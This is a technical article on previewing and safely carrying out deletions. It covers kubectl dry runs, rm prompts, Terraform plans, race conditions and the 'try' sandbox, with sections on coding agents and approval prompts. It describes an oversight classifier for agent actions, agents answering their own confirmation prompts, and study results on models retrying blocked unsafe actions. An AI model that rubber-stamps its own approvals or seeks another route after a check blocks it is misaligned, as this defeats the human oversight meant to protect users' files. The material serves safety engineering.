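| `kubectl delete pods --all -n shop` | Each pod | The deployment's controllers start replacements |
| `kubectl delete deployment web -n shop` | The deployment | Its pods stop |
| The same with `--cascade=orphan` | The deployment | Its pods keep running |
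| `kubectl delete pvc orders -n shop` | The claim | The disk may be deleted |
| `kubectl delete namespace shop` | The namespace | Everything in it is deleted |

The first preview lists every target because `kubectl` expands `--all` into a list of pods and sends a request for each one. For the other commands, controllers find the additional targets later. The second and third commands print the same line even though only one of them takes the website down.

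`kubectl delete` also has an `--interactive` option, which lists the objects and asks for confirmation. If the user confirms, it deletes only the listed objects, so a pod created while the user was reading the list is kept. A dry run followed by a separate `--all` command would delete that pod. But `--interactive` matches objects by type, namespace and name, so it would still delete a new object that had taken the name of a listed one. For a namespace, the list would again contain only the namespace, not the objects inside it.

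### Why the flag has named values

`--dry-run` was originally a true-or-false flag that always ran the client version. When server dry runs reached beta in version 1.13, `kubectl apply` gained a separate flag for them, `--server-dry-run`. *KEP-576* records that users had trouble finding this flag, even though it often did what they expected from a dry run. Presumably, people typed `--dry-run`, saw no errors, and believed that the server had accepted their configuration.

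Changing the meaning of `--dry-run` would have broken scripts that relied on the client-side dry run, so `kubectl` 1.18 began replacing the old forms with the values `none`, `client` and `server`. Under the design, `--dry-run` without a value would temporarily mean `client` and produce a warning, and the value would become compulsory later. Kubernetes' reference page for version 1.36 still shows the value as optional.

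Because the value of `--dry-run` is optional, if someone types a space instead of the equals sign, as in `kubectl delete pod web --dry-run server`, `kubectl` treats `server` as the name of a second pod. It then previews the deletion of both pods in client mode. Nothing is deleted, but the server hasn't checked anything.

Leaving out the dry-run value is harmless in `kubectl` but dangerous in programs that send requests directly to the API server. According to the API documentation, `?dryRun=All` requests a dry run, but `?dryRun` with no value means a real run, so a script that omits the value can delete a namespace. Huawei Cloud's *Deleting a Namespace* (2025) specifies that an unrecognised value, such as `?dryRun=true`, produces an error and no further processing.

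The first proposal, Pelisse's *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers* (2018), would have avoided this by treating any request that included the parameter as a dry run, even if the value was `dry-run=false`. Two other developers, Daniel Smith and Jordan Liggitt, found that strange, and Pelisse agreed to look at how other parameters worked. Smith and Liggitt were right that `false` should mean false, but an empty value is ambiguous, and rejecting it would have been safer.

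### Servers that don't support the parameter

Pelisse was mainly concerned about older servers, which could ignore the unfamiliar `dryRun` parameter and process the rest of the request as usual. Someone using a new `kubectl` with an old cluster would then delete an object when they only meant to preview the deletion. Pelisse wanted to add the parameter to servers as early as possible, before many clients began to use it. Kubernetes' early documentation describes it as an alpha feature that administrators had to turn on in version 1.12.

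The discussion also produced a way for `kubectl` to check that a server supports dry runs before sending a request. The API server publishes a machine-readable description, in a format called OpenAPI, of the requests it accepts and their parameters. `kubectl` could download this description, look for `dryRun`, and refuse to send the request if the parameter was missing. The test plan in *KEP-576* lists a test file for this check.

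The checking code is still in Kubernetes' *query_param_verifier.go* (2019), but in a recent version the only parameter it supports is `fieldValidation`, which controls how the server treats unrecognised fields. The `kubectl delete` code described above doesn't check for `dryRun` support either, but sends the request and relies on the server.

Dropping the check is reasonable for Kubernetes' own API server, since versions from before 2018 are long out of support. It is riskier for clusters that pass some requests on to additional API servers written by other developers. Smith mentioned these servers in 2018 and wasn't sure how to make the parameter work for them. Finding `dryRun` in the published description wouldn't prove that it works, though, because a server can list a parameter without acting on it.

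Support for server dry runs can vary between object types on the same cluster, as in the OpenShift defect, where a server dry run deleted an image tag but left a secret alone. An unfamiliar type is worth testing by creating a disposable object of that type, running the deletion on it with `--dry-run=server`, and listing it to check that it still exists.

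## Asking before each deletion: rm -i

`rm`, the standard Unix command for deleting files, has no dry run. For safety, people often recommend its `-i` option, which makes it ask before each deletion. The dry runs described so far finish before the real run begins, but `rm -i` names one file, waits for an answer, deletes the file if the answer is yes, and then moves on to the next. The user can't see the full list of targets until the work is nearly over.

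### Six questions for two files

Suppose the directory `archive` contains `invoice.txt` and a directory `scans`, which holds `passport.jpg`. The `-r` option makes `rm` delete directories along with their contents. With GNU's version, `rm -ri archive` asks six questions, though the order within a directory can vary:

| Question | What happens after "yes" |
|---|---|
| descend into directory 'archive'? | Nothing yet |
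| remove regular file 'archive/invoice.txt'? | `rm` deletes the invoice |
| descend into directory 'archive/scans'? | Nothing yet |
| remove regular file 'archive/scans/passport.jpg'? | `rm` deletes the scan |
| remove directory 'archive/scans'? | `rm` deletes the empty directory |
| remove directory 'archive'? | `rm` deletes the empty directory |

Someone who sees `passport.jpg` in the fourth question and realises this is the wrong directory can press Ctrl-C, but `rm` has already deleted the invoice.

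`rm` asks two questions about each non-empty directory. The POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024) explains that the first lets the user "prune" the search. If the user answers "no" to the third question, `rm` skips `scans` without showing `passport.jpg`, so the questions may not give a full list even by the end.

Answering "no" to every prompt gives a crude preview. `rm -i *.log` prompts for each matching file by name, and each "no" leaves that file in place. This doesn't work with `-r`, because the first "no" stops `rm` from entering the directory.

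`rm` also exits with status 0, which normally means success, even if the user refuses every deletion. A script or agent that checks only the exit status can't detect whether the files are still there.

### Asking once, and which option wins

GNU's `rm` also has a `-I` option, which asks for confirmation once if the command names more than three files or uses `-r`. Answering "no" cancels the whole command. The patch that proposed `-I` on a GNU mailing list (2006) described it as "Less intrusive than -i".

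The `rm -I` prompt gives the number of arguments but not their names. For `rm -rI archive`, it requests confirmation to remove one argument recursively, with the same wording whether the directory is empty or holds a million files. The count is more useful with wildcards, because the shell expands them before `rm` starts. If someone expects to delete a dozen log files but types a stray space, as in `rm -I * .log`, a prompt about 400 arguments might stop them. Without `-r`, `-I` doesn't prompt for three or fewer files. POSIX doesn't include the option, so portable scripts can't rely on it.

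The option `-f` turns off the prompts. If a command contains both `-i` and `-f`, the later one takes effect, according to The Open Group and the manual page for GNU's *rm*. So `rm -f -i notes.txt` prompts first, while `rm -i -f notes.txt` deletes the file without prompting. The GNU page applies the same rule to `-f` followed by `-I`. The order also matters when the letters are combined, so `-rfi` prompts and `-rif` doesn't. With `git clean`, by contrast, `-n` prevents deletion wherever it appears.

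### When nobody is at the keyboard

`rm -i` reads its answers from standard input, a stream of text that normally comes from the keyboard but can come from a file or another program. POSIX requires `rm -i` to ask and to read an answer even if there is no terminal, so whether it deletes a file depends on what is in the stream.

If standard input is empty, `rm -i` prints its question, receives no answer and skips the file. This is the safest outcome, but the exit status still indicates success, so an agent might report that it has deleted the files.

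If another program supplies the answers, `rm` accepts them. `yes | rm -ri archive` deletes everything, because `yes` prints "y" until something stops it. The same can happen by accident, as in this loop:

```
ls | while read -r f; do rm -i "$f"; done
```

Suppose `ls` prints `april.csv` and then `yearly.csv`. The loop passes the first name to `rm`, which asks whether to delete `april.csv` and reads the next line of the same stream, `yearly.csv`, as the answer. That line begins with "y", which counts as a yes in English-language settings, so `rm` deletes `april.csv`.

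If the stream stays open but nothing arrives, `rm` waits. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in *The cursor agent doesn't support "interactive" commands* that the agent sometimes hung at a y/n question even in a mode meant to run without approvals. Some projects avoid this by removing the question. *Agent Instructions*, a file for agents in a project that uses the issue tracker Beads, tells them to write `rm -f file` and never plain `rm file`, in case the user's settings add `-i`, and recommends `rm -rf` for directories. At least one other project has the same instructions.

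This stops the hanging, but it doesn't give the agent a list of files. `-f` also suppresses the error for a file that doesn't exist, so the agent may not notice a mistyped name.

### An agent answering its own question

A harness can pass the question to a person instead. VS Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) introduced this for the editor's agents. When a command asks for input, the question appears in the chat, with the default or first option as the main button. VS Code's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025) added an opt-in setting that lets the agent answer prompts like "Confirm? y/n" itself. The editor's current Autopilot mode approves every tool and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

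If the agent answers the prompts, its answers add nothing as approval, because they come from the same model that proposed the deletion. Suppose the agent ran `rm -ri archive` because it wrongly believed that the directory held only duplicates. It still believes this when `rm` prompts it about `invoice.txt`, so it answers yes. The prompts do show file names the agent may not have seen before, and a capable agent might well stop at `passport.jpg`. But a listing would have shown it both names before it deleted the invoice.

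An independent check has to come from a person or program that could reasonably disagree, such as a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier that reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. The classifier may still share some of the agent's blind spots, since both are Claude models.

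The classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands either, which protects it from hostile instructions hidden in files. But if the agent runs `git clean -n` first, the classifier's input shows that the preview ran but not which files it listed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier now gets the project's current `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, which partly makes up for the missing output.

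### Where the alias is missing

Many people put the line `alias rm='rm -i'` in their shell's startup file. An alias is an abbreviation that the shell expands when it is the first word of a command, so plain `rm` now asks before deleting each file. But people get used to being asked. Someone who habitually types `rm *` and answers no for the files worth keeping will lose those files on a machine without the alias. Others tire of the questions and type `rm -rf`, which the shell expands to `rm -i -rf`. The later `-f` overrides the `-i`, so `rm` deletes everything without asking.

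AI agents often run `rm` without the user's alias for it. Wu (2026), in *Why alias rm=trash Cannot Stop an AI Agent from rm -rf*, tested an alias meant to send deleted files to the Mac's Trash. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran their commands through `zsh -c` or `bash -c`, which didn't load the alias. Even if loaded, it wouldn't have affected `/bin/rm`, `xargs rm` or `find -delete`.

Other harnesses handle aliases differently. A Cursor user reported in *Interactive tools hang cursor command execution* that aliases for other commands were active in the agent's terminal and made it hang. VS Code loads `~/.bashrc` before an agent's commands only if the user turns on a setting, according to its *Use tools with agents*. The same alias can therefore make one agent hang and have no effect on another. To check whether the alias is active, the user can ask the agent to run `type rm`, which in bash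 prints either the alias or the program's path.

### Listing first, then deleting

It is usually better to print the list with one command, read it, and delete with another. The list is reliable only if both commands resolve the same names in the same way.

| Listing | Deletion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `printf '<%s>\n' *.log` | `rm *.log` | Same shell settings, directory and quotation marks |
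| `find archive` | `rm -r archive` | `find` can read every subdirectory and doesn't follow symbolic links |
| `find . -name '*.log'` | The same line with `-delete` at the end | Nothing else in the line changes |
| `find . -name '*.log' -print0 > list` | `xargs -0 rm < list` | Same directory, and each name still refers to the same file |

`echo`, which many people use for the first kind of listing, can hide a mistake. If `DIR` contains `old notes`, then `echo rm -r $DIR` prints `rm -r old notes`, which looks right. But `$DIR` is unquoted, so bash splits the value at the space, and the real command would delete two items, `old` and `notes`. The `printf` form shows the split because it prints each argument in its own brackets.

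The listing and the deletion also have to quote the filename the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, the agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell replaces an unquoted tilde with that directory's path. `printf '<%s>\n' ~` would have shown the path. If the agent had quoted the tilde in the listing but not in the deletion, it would have seen only a harmless `<~>`.

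Printing the arguments doesn't show what is inside a directory. `find archive` lists everything in it, including names that begin with a dot and the contents of subdirectories, both of which `ls archive` omits.

In the `find` method from Janetakis, the position of `-delete` matters. `find` evaluates its conditions from left to right, so `find . -delete -name '*.log'` tries to delete each file before checking its name. `-delete` also makes `find` process a directory's contents before the directory itself, which disables `-prune`, the usual way to skip a directory. GNU's `find` refuses to run that combination, but other versions may delete files that weren't in the listing. If the user uses `-exec rm -r {} +` instead of `-delete`, the command deletes any matching directory and all its contents, most of which may not have appeared in the listing.

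The last row of the table is the closest here to a Terraform saved plan, because a log file created after the listing won't be deleted. The `-print0` option separates names with a null character, which no file name can contain. An ordinary list puts each name on a new line, so a file whose name contains a line break can look like two files.

### How people answer repeated questions

`rm -i` also depends on the user reading each question. Older research on security warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. People who use coding agents now face this problem daily, because many harnesses ask before each command.

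Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Deletions may get more attention, since 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. These figures are self-reported, and people are probably less careful than they say. A much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found that only 3 of 16 participants read the prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

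Anthropic said in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were presumably safe, and an attentive user would have approved those too, so the high rates alone don't prove carelessness.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

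These figures warrant caution because the testers weren't working on their own files, so they had less to lose, and because Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The fall from 17% to 5% might also partly reflect who was still being tested, if people who reached 50 prompts had been clicking quickly all along. Still, 13.6% would be worrying unless the correction for these problems were very large.

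A similar drift appears in code review, where people have more time to think. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how often reviewers approved code changes submitted by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. Growing trust in better agents could explain some of this, but the reviewers' comments were more consistent with habituation.

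Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could write standing rules mostly chose "ask", so they were still prompted, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the original request.

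The content of the prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. `rm -i` is better in this one respect because it prints the actual file name, while a raw command may contain variables and wildcards.

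Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But they make it plausible that people would give more thought to one question that lists all the files than to the fortieth question about a single file.

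## Later steps and changed state: why a correct preview can mislead

Listing files before deleting them can still go wrong when both commands work as documented. One step of a job may produce the names that the next step deletes, so a preview that skips the first step can't list them. The files may also change while somebody is reading the list.

### A three-line script

Suppose Anna and Ben have each written a list of files they no longer need, and this script cleans up:

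```
sort -u anna.txt ben.txt > delete.txt
xargs rm < delete.txt
find . -type d -empty -delete
```

The first line merges the two lists, the second deletes every file on the merged list, and the third deletes any directory that is now empty. Anna listed `reports/2024/jan.csv`, Ben listed `reports/2024/feb.csv`, and `reports` contains nothing else. The script therefore deletes both files, then `reports/2024`, then `reports`.

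A preview that runs none of these lines can't show any of this. `delete.txt` doesn't exist yet, so the second line has no names to print, and no directory is empty yet. A `delete.txt` left over from last month would make the result worse, because the preview would list last month's files and look complete.

One option is to run the first line for real, since it only writes a list. (`make -n` similarly runs lines containing `$(MAKE)`.) The preview then shows the two files, but running the line overwrites the old `delete.txt`. The preview still misses the directories, which become empty only after the second line has deleted something. To include them, the previewing program would have to track what would already be deleted by that point. Its author could write that for `rm` and `find`, but not for every program a script might call.

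Even within the third line, later steps depend on earlier ones. Once the two files are gone, `find . -type d -empty` prints only `reports/2024`, because `reports` still contains a directory. With `-delete` added, `find` removes `reports/2024`, then finds `reports` empty and removes it too. So the usual method of listing with `find` and then adding `-delete` can remove a directory that wasn't on the list, even if nothing else in the line or on the disk has changed.

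### Dependencies known in advance and found while running

A distinction from research on build systems such as `make` helps explain this problem. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) calls a dependency static if the build system can find it by reading the instructions, and dynamic if it depends on a value that the build computes. The paper applies this distinction to what a task reads, but it works equally well for what a task deletes.

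Their main example is an archive called `release.tar`. One task joins two lists of files into `release.txt`, and the next packs every file named there into the archive. The build instructions don't name those files, and `release.txt` might not exist before the build starts. A makefile can't express these dependencies directly. Shake, a build system that Mitchell developed, brings `release.txt` up to date, reads it, and then brings each file it names up to date. If somebody adds `README` to one of the original lists, Shake discovers the new dependency partway through the build.

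The paper also contains what amounts to a dry run. Each task gets its inputs by calling a function, `fetch`, with each input's name. Mokhov and colleagues swap in a version of `fetch` that records the name and returns no value. For a spreadsheet cell with the formula `A1 + A2`, this lists `A1` and `A2` without adding them.

The trick of recording cell names without real values fails for `INDIRECT("A" & C1)`, an Excel formula that joins the letter A to whatever is in C1 and reads the cell of that name. If C1 contains 1, the formula reads A1. The name can't be known without the value of C1, so the researchers have to run such tasks on real values and record what each one reads. *Free Applicative Functors* (Capriotti and Kaposi, 2014) states the general limit, that it is "impossible to examine the structure of a monadic computation without executing it". "Monadic" here means that the result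 of one step can determine the next step.

### Estimates that are too long or too short

Some programs fall between these extremes because they choose from a fixed set of actions. *Selective Applicative Functors* (Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues, 2019) describes a way of writing programs so that every possible effect is visible before the program runs, even though the program selects among them as it runs. A previewer can then list everything the program might do (an over-estimate) and what it is certain to do (an under-estimate).

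The example code in Debian's *Build.hs* has a cell that reads C1, then reads B2 if C1 is 1 and A2 otherwise. The over-estimate of what it reads is C1, B2 and A2, and the under-estimate is C1 alone. A second example reads two cells to work out which of four others it needs. It actually reads three cells, but the over-estimate lists six and the under-estimate lists one.

The same thing happens with deletions:

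```
if grep -q done backup.log; then rm -r old; else rm -r tmp; fi
```

The over-estimate lists both directories, while the under-estimate lists nothing. The over-estimate is much more useful to someone deciding whether to run the line, because if they can spare everything on it, the command won't delete anything they need. An under-estimate can only confirm that something will happen. Ansible's check mode produces under-estimates when it skips a hand-written command, while Terraform's plans tend to over-estimate by listing updates that may turn out to be unnecessary.

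An over-estimate can also be too long to be useful. If one step writes a file name to `name.txt` and the next runs `rm "$(cat name.txt)"`, the only safe over-estimate is a list of every file the user has permission to delete.

### Why no previewer works for every program

It's natural to hope that a clever enough tool could close this gap and predict exactly what any program would do. A short argument rules this out. Suppose somebody has written a program called `preview` that always finishes and always gives the right answer. It succeeds if the script it examines would delete a file, and fails if the script wouldn't. Now put this line in a script, in a directory that contains `notes.txt`:

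```
if preview "$0"; then exit; else rm notes.txt; fi
```

`$0` is the script's own name, so the script runs `preview` on itself and then does the opposite of what `preview` predicts. If `preview` predicts a deletion, the script exits without deleting anything. If it predicts none, the script deletes `notes.txt`. Either way `preview` is wrong, so no such program can exist. This is related to the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

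The argument still allows for exact previews of particular programs, such as `git clean`, and for a general tool that sometimes overestimates or gives up. Hardly anyone writes scripts like this one, and previews usually fail for more ordinary reasons. For example, a script may download its list of files from a server each night. Even if the code is easy to understand, a preview run in the afternoon can't show what that night's list will contain.

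### A file that arrives after the listing

A preview can also be exact when it is made and wrong a few minutes later. Here a user is tidying a project directory that a colleague, or another agent, also writes to:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The user runs `git clean -n`, which lists `scratch.txt` |
| 14:01 | The colleague's program saves `results.csv` in the same directory |
| 14:02 | The user finishes reading the list and decides that `scratch.txt` can go |
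| 14:03 | The user runs `git clean -f`, which deletes `scratch.txt` and `results.csv` |

Git doesn't keep the earlier list, so at 14:03 it looks for untracked files again and finds two. It prints "Removing results.csv" only after deleting the file.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A fact changes between the time someone checks it and the time they act on it. Asking a person to approve the action makes the gap longer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example with a team's spending limit. The team has spent 9 credits, and two operations each pass the check against that figure, but together they take the total to 11. If the first operation has to wait for a person's approval, the second can go through in the meantime. The paper's remedy is to check the budget again when the approval arrives, and to refuse the first operation even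 though a person has just approved it.

Agents have to recognise the problem too. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a test that an agent fails if it relies on an earlier check when it takes a high-impact action.

### Repeating the preview

The simplest remedy is to make the preview again just before acting and stop if it differs from the one the user approved:

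```
git clean -n > /tmp/approved
git clean -n | cmp - /tmp/approved && git clean -f
```

The user runs the first line, reads the saved list, and then runs the second line, which deletes the files only if the new list is identical. The list has to be saved outside the project, or it would itself be a new untracked file. In the example above, `cmp` would detect the difference caused by `results.csv`, and the deletion wouldn't start. HashiCorp similarly recommends that Terraform users check the final plan again even if colleagues have already reviewed an earlier one.

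This shortens the gap from minutes to milliseconds but doesn't remove it. It also compares only what the preview prints, so it misses new work in `scratch.txt`, or a new file in a directory that Git lists on one line. The second check can also be out of date, because large systems often keep several copies of their data, and a copy that lags behind the original can return the same old answer twice. The *LPS-Bench* test includes such delays by design.

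### Acting only on the listed items

The user could instead run `rm scratch.txt` or, if the list is long, save it and pass it to `xargs`. Neither approach deletes `results.csv`, even if that file is created just before the command runs. This is probably the best choice for untracked files in the user's own project.

But a name on the list may refer to different contents by the time the command runs. If the colleague's program had overwritten `scratch.txt` at 14:01, the user would delete the new contents. If the list includes a directory and the command is `rm -r`, it also deletes anything added to the directory since the list was made.

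An attacker can even make a name lead to a different file. GNU's *Deleting Files* describes an administrator who clears old files from `/var/tmp/stuff`, where other users can write. The search finds a file called `passwd`. Before `rm` runs, an attacker renames `stuff` and puts a symbolic link to `/etc` in its place, so `rm` deletes `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts. Saving the list of files for someone to review would give the attacker much more time to make the swap.

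GNU recommends `find` with `-delete`, which deletes each file from inside the directory where it found it, so the swapped link can't redirect the deletion. But this command searches again, so it would also delete any matching file added since the listing. Neither command prevents both problems. The swapped link is the greater risk if strangers can write to the directory; in a private directory, the newly added file is.

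### What Terraform checks before applying a saved plan

A saved Terraform plan records the settings each resource should end up with, as well as the resource's name. Terraform checks whether the plan is stale before applying it, but the check covers less than many users probably assume.

Each version of the state file has a serial number, which goes up when Terraform saves a new version, and a lineage, an identifier that stays the same across versions. Terraform copies both into the plan. When the user applies the plan, both must exactly match the latest state file, according to apparentlymart's answer to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. A different serial produces the error "Saved plan is stale", and a different lineage produces an error about the plan not matching the state.

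This catches a colleague's `terraform apply`, which normally changes the state file, but not an edit to a database's settings on the AWS website, which doesn't change the state file. HashiCorp warns people who use `-auto-approve` to make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. The same precaution makes sense for saved plans, which Terraform also applies without a confirmation prompt.

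Terraform's check for stale plans can also reject harmless ones. kansberry ran two jobs that shared a configuration. The first job changed nothing, but Terraform still rejected the second job's plan as stale. When kansberry later tested an apply with no changes, the state's serial and lineage stayed the same, and the discussion ended without an explanation for the rejection.

Terraform checks the plan again during the apply. According to its description of how it changes a resource, it has the provider plan each resource a second time once everything that resource depends on is up to date. Any value specified in the first plan must be the same in the second, but a value marked "(known after apply)" can become anything of the right type. In a GitHub report titled *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes between plan and apply*, a user had removed a server,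 which altered a generated file after the plan was made. Terraform caught the change with this check, and the apply stopped with an error. By the time Terraform finds a mismatch, it may already have changed other resources.

Refreshing just before making the plan helps, but the same document calls refreshing "a best effort operation". The provider can't read the current values of write-only settings, and an older provider may not support newer features of the cloud service.

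A saved plan also can't be reused if its apply fails halfway. *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* describes a user who tried to reread a plan in a second window during a long apply and got the "stale" error, because the apply had already changed the state. The apply then failed, and the plan was still stale. Finishing the job requires a new plan, which someone should review as carefully as the first.

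### Making the write conditional

The remaining option is to put the check into the request that makes the change. Suppose a database table called `files` has a version number for each entry and a count of the jobs that still use it:

```
DELETE FROM files WHERE id = 42 AND version = 17;
DELETE FROM files WHERE id = 42 AND jobs_using = 0;
```

The first line deletes the entry only if nobody has changed it since the user saw version 17. The second ignores the version and deletes the entry only if no job is using the file. If someone has merely added a comment, taking the entry to version 18, only the second line deletes it. If a new job has started using the file, neither line does. The database checks the condition as it makes the change, so the check can't be out of date.

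Many services offer something like this. HashiCorp's hosted version of Terraform refuses an uploaded state file unless its serial is higher than the current one (*HTTP 412 Status Encountered When Uploading a New State File Version*). A Kubernetes deletion request can include the object's unique identifier, so that it won't delete a newer object with the same name. But Unix-like systems have no standard request for deleting an ordinary file only if its contents are unchanged, so they delete whatever is at the given path.

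### An experiment with stale but safe actions

A version check can block an action that would have been fine, because most changes are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports how often different checks do this.

They defined sixteen operations an agent might carry out on a company's systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role, and listed the facts that must hold for each. They then paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one example, an agent sees that version 17 of a copy of some data has passed validation, and proposes to put the copy into use. Before the agent can do so, the copy might fail validation, which would change the version to 18 and make the proposal unsafe. An audit entry might also change the version to 18, but without affecting safety, or somebody might write a note elsewhere in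 the system, which would leave the version at 17.

The researchers ran these cases in a simulator and on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In the main PostgreSQL test, a second program made its change at the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write if the method left a gap there. Each method went through 3,520 trials, including 1,600 with a harmless change.

| Method | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Median time |
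|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 0% | 45.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write separately | 0% | 45.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 0.13 ms |
| Block if the item's version has changed | 80% | 0% | 0.10 ms |
| Block if a listed fact no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction (the database detects conflicts) | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
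| Lock the item, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

The percentages depend heavily on the mix of cases, which the researchers chose. The 45.5% is five in eleven, and the test had eleven conditions, so writing without a check apparently failed in every condition where it could fail. The 80% depends on how many of the harmless changes altered the version. The table does establish the order of the methods, and it shows that a separate check gives no protection against a change made between the check and the write.

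A second test measured how often a change would fall between the check and the write by chance. Up to sixteen programs each made about twenty changes a second at random times, while simulated agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds before acting. Writing without a check was unsafe in as many as 66.0% of attempts. Checking again immediately before the write reduced this to at most 0.2%. Repeating a preview therefore works well against accidental changes but poorly against an attacker who times a change to fall in that gap.

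Blocking harmless changes also reduced the share of attempts that agents completed safely. With sixteen programs running and 70% of their changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the test of the listed facts, 33.5% with the version check, and 3.5% with the check on the whole system.

The times in the table are too short for a person to notice. The bigger drawback of the two transaction methods is that they interfere with other work. The serializable version had to retry in every forced trial that changed the item, and the lock makes other programs wait.

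### What the agents got wrong

The researchers scripted the proposals in both of those tests. For a separate comparison, three small open models wrote 3,456 proposals, and the researchers replayed each one under every method. In the simulator, acting on the proposals without a check was unsafe 41.7% of the time for both Gemma4-8B and the much larger Gemma4-31B. A better model doesn't help if the state changes after the model has read it. The models' stated confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance.

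The version check was safe when the harness stored the version the agent had seen, but when it relied on the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen. If it wrote 18 instead of 17, and a harmful change then made the item version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly, and stronger models presumably would too, but it is easy to have the harness store it instead.

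### Facts that nobody listed

Testing listed facts works only if the list is complete. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired and a file that a new job had just started to use. The fact-based check let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped three of them, because those changes happened to alter the item's version, but missed the other two, which were in different tables. A version check is therefore a sensible default where nobody is sure which facts matter, even though it will block a lot of safe work.

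The researchers tried to repair one of the missed cases, the deletion of a file that a new job needs. They first added a condition that no job in the other table refers to the file. This worked if the job's entry was already complete when the deletion began. If the two overlapped, the database checked the condition against a slightly older view of the other table, and the deletion was unsafe in all 100 trials. Making both programs lock the file's entry before doing anything else solved the problem and raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. Because the program that adds jobs must also take the lock, whoever writes the deletion can't fix this alone.

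Permissions can also change before the write. When a separate service checked the agent's authority beforehand, 9.1% of the forced trials ended in an unsafe write because somebody had revoked the permission after the check.

Finally, the study measured how often models retried an unsafe action after a check blocked it. When the message gave only the new version number and a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried 48.2% of the time. Giving them the true current state lowered this to 26.6%. Adding that a required condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%. The checks would still stop these repeat attempts, but an agent that is told why it was blocked is less likely to look for another way to do the same thing.

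## Running a command in isolation when it has no dry run

The script that merges Anna's and Ben's lists has no dry run, and a preview that skips its first line can't show what the later lines would delete. The user can instead run the whole script but store everything it writes in a separate place, then look at the changes and keep them or throw them away.

A free Linux program called `try` does this for any command typed after its name. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how `try` works and compares it with several built-in dry runs.

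### How try captures changes

When the user types `try sh cleanup.sh`, the following happens:

1. `try` creates an empty temporary directory, called the upper directory, to hold the changes.
2. It combines the upper directory with the real files using OverlayFS, a part of Linux that shows several directories as one. OverlayFS looks for each file in the upper directory first and then in the real directory underneath.
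3. It starts the script in a namespace, which gives a process its own view of the system. The combined directories appear there under their usual names, such as `/home` and `/etc`, so nobody has to edit the script.
4. The script runs. If it creates or changes a file, OverlayFS puts the new version in the upper directory. If it deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker there, called a whiteout, that hides the real one.
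5. `try` lists the changes it finds in the upper directory and asks whether to commit them. If the user agrees, it moves the new versions over the originals and deletes whatever the whiteouts were hiding. Otherwise the real files stay as they were.

None of this requires administrator rights.

### The clean-up script under try

If the script is in `/home/anna/project`, `try` should report something like this, leaving out the name of the temporary directory at the start of each path:

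```
Changes detected in the following files:

/home/anna/project/delete.txt (modified/added)
/home/anna/project/reports (deleted)

Commit these changes? [y/N]
```

The script's first line puts `delete.txt` in the upper directory, and the second line reads it from there. The two reports are gone by the time `find` starts, so it removes the empty directories as it would in a real run. Each command works on the files as the previous one left them, so nothing has to predict the results.

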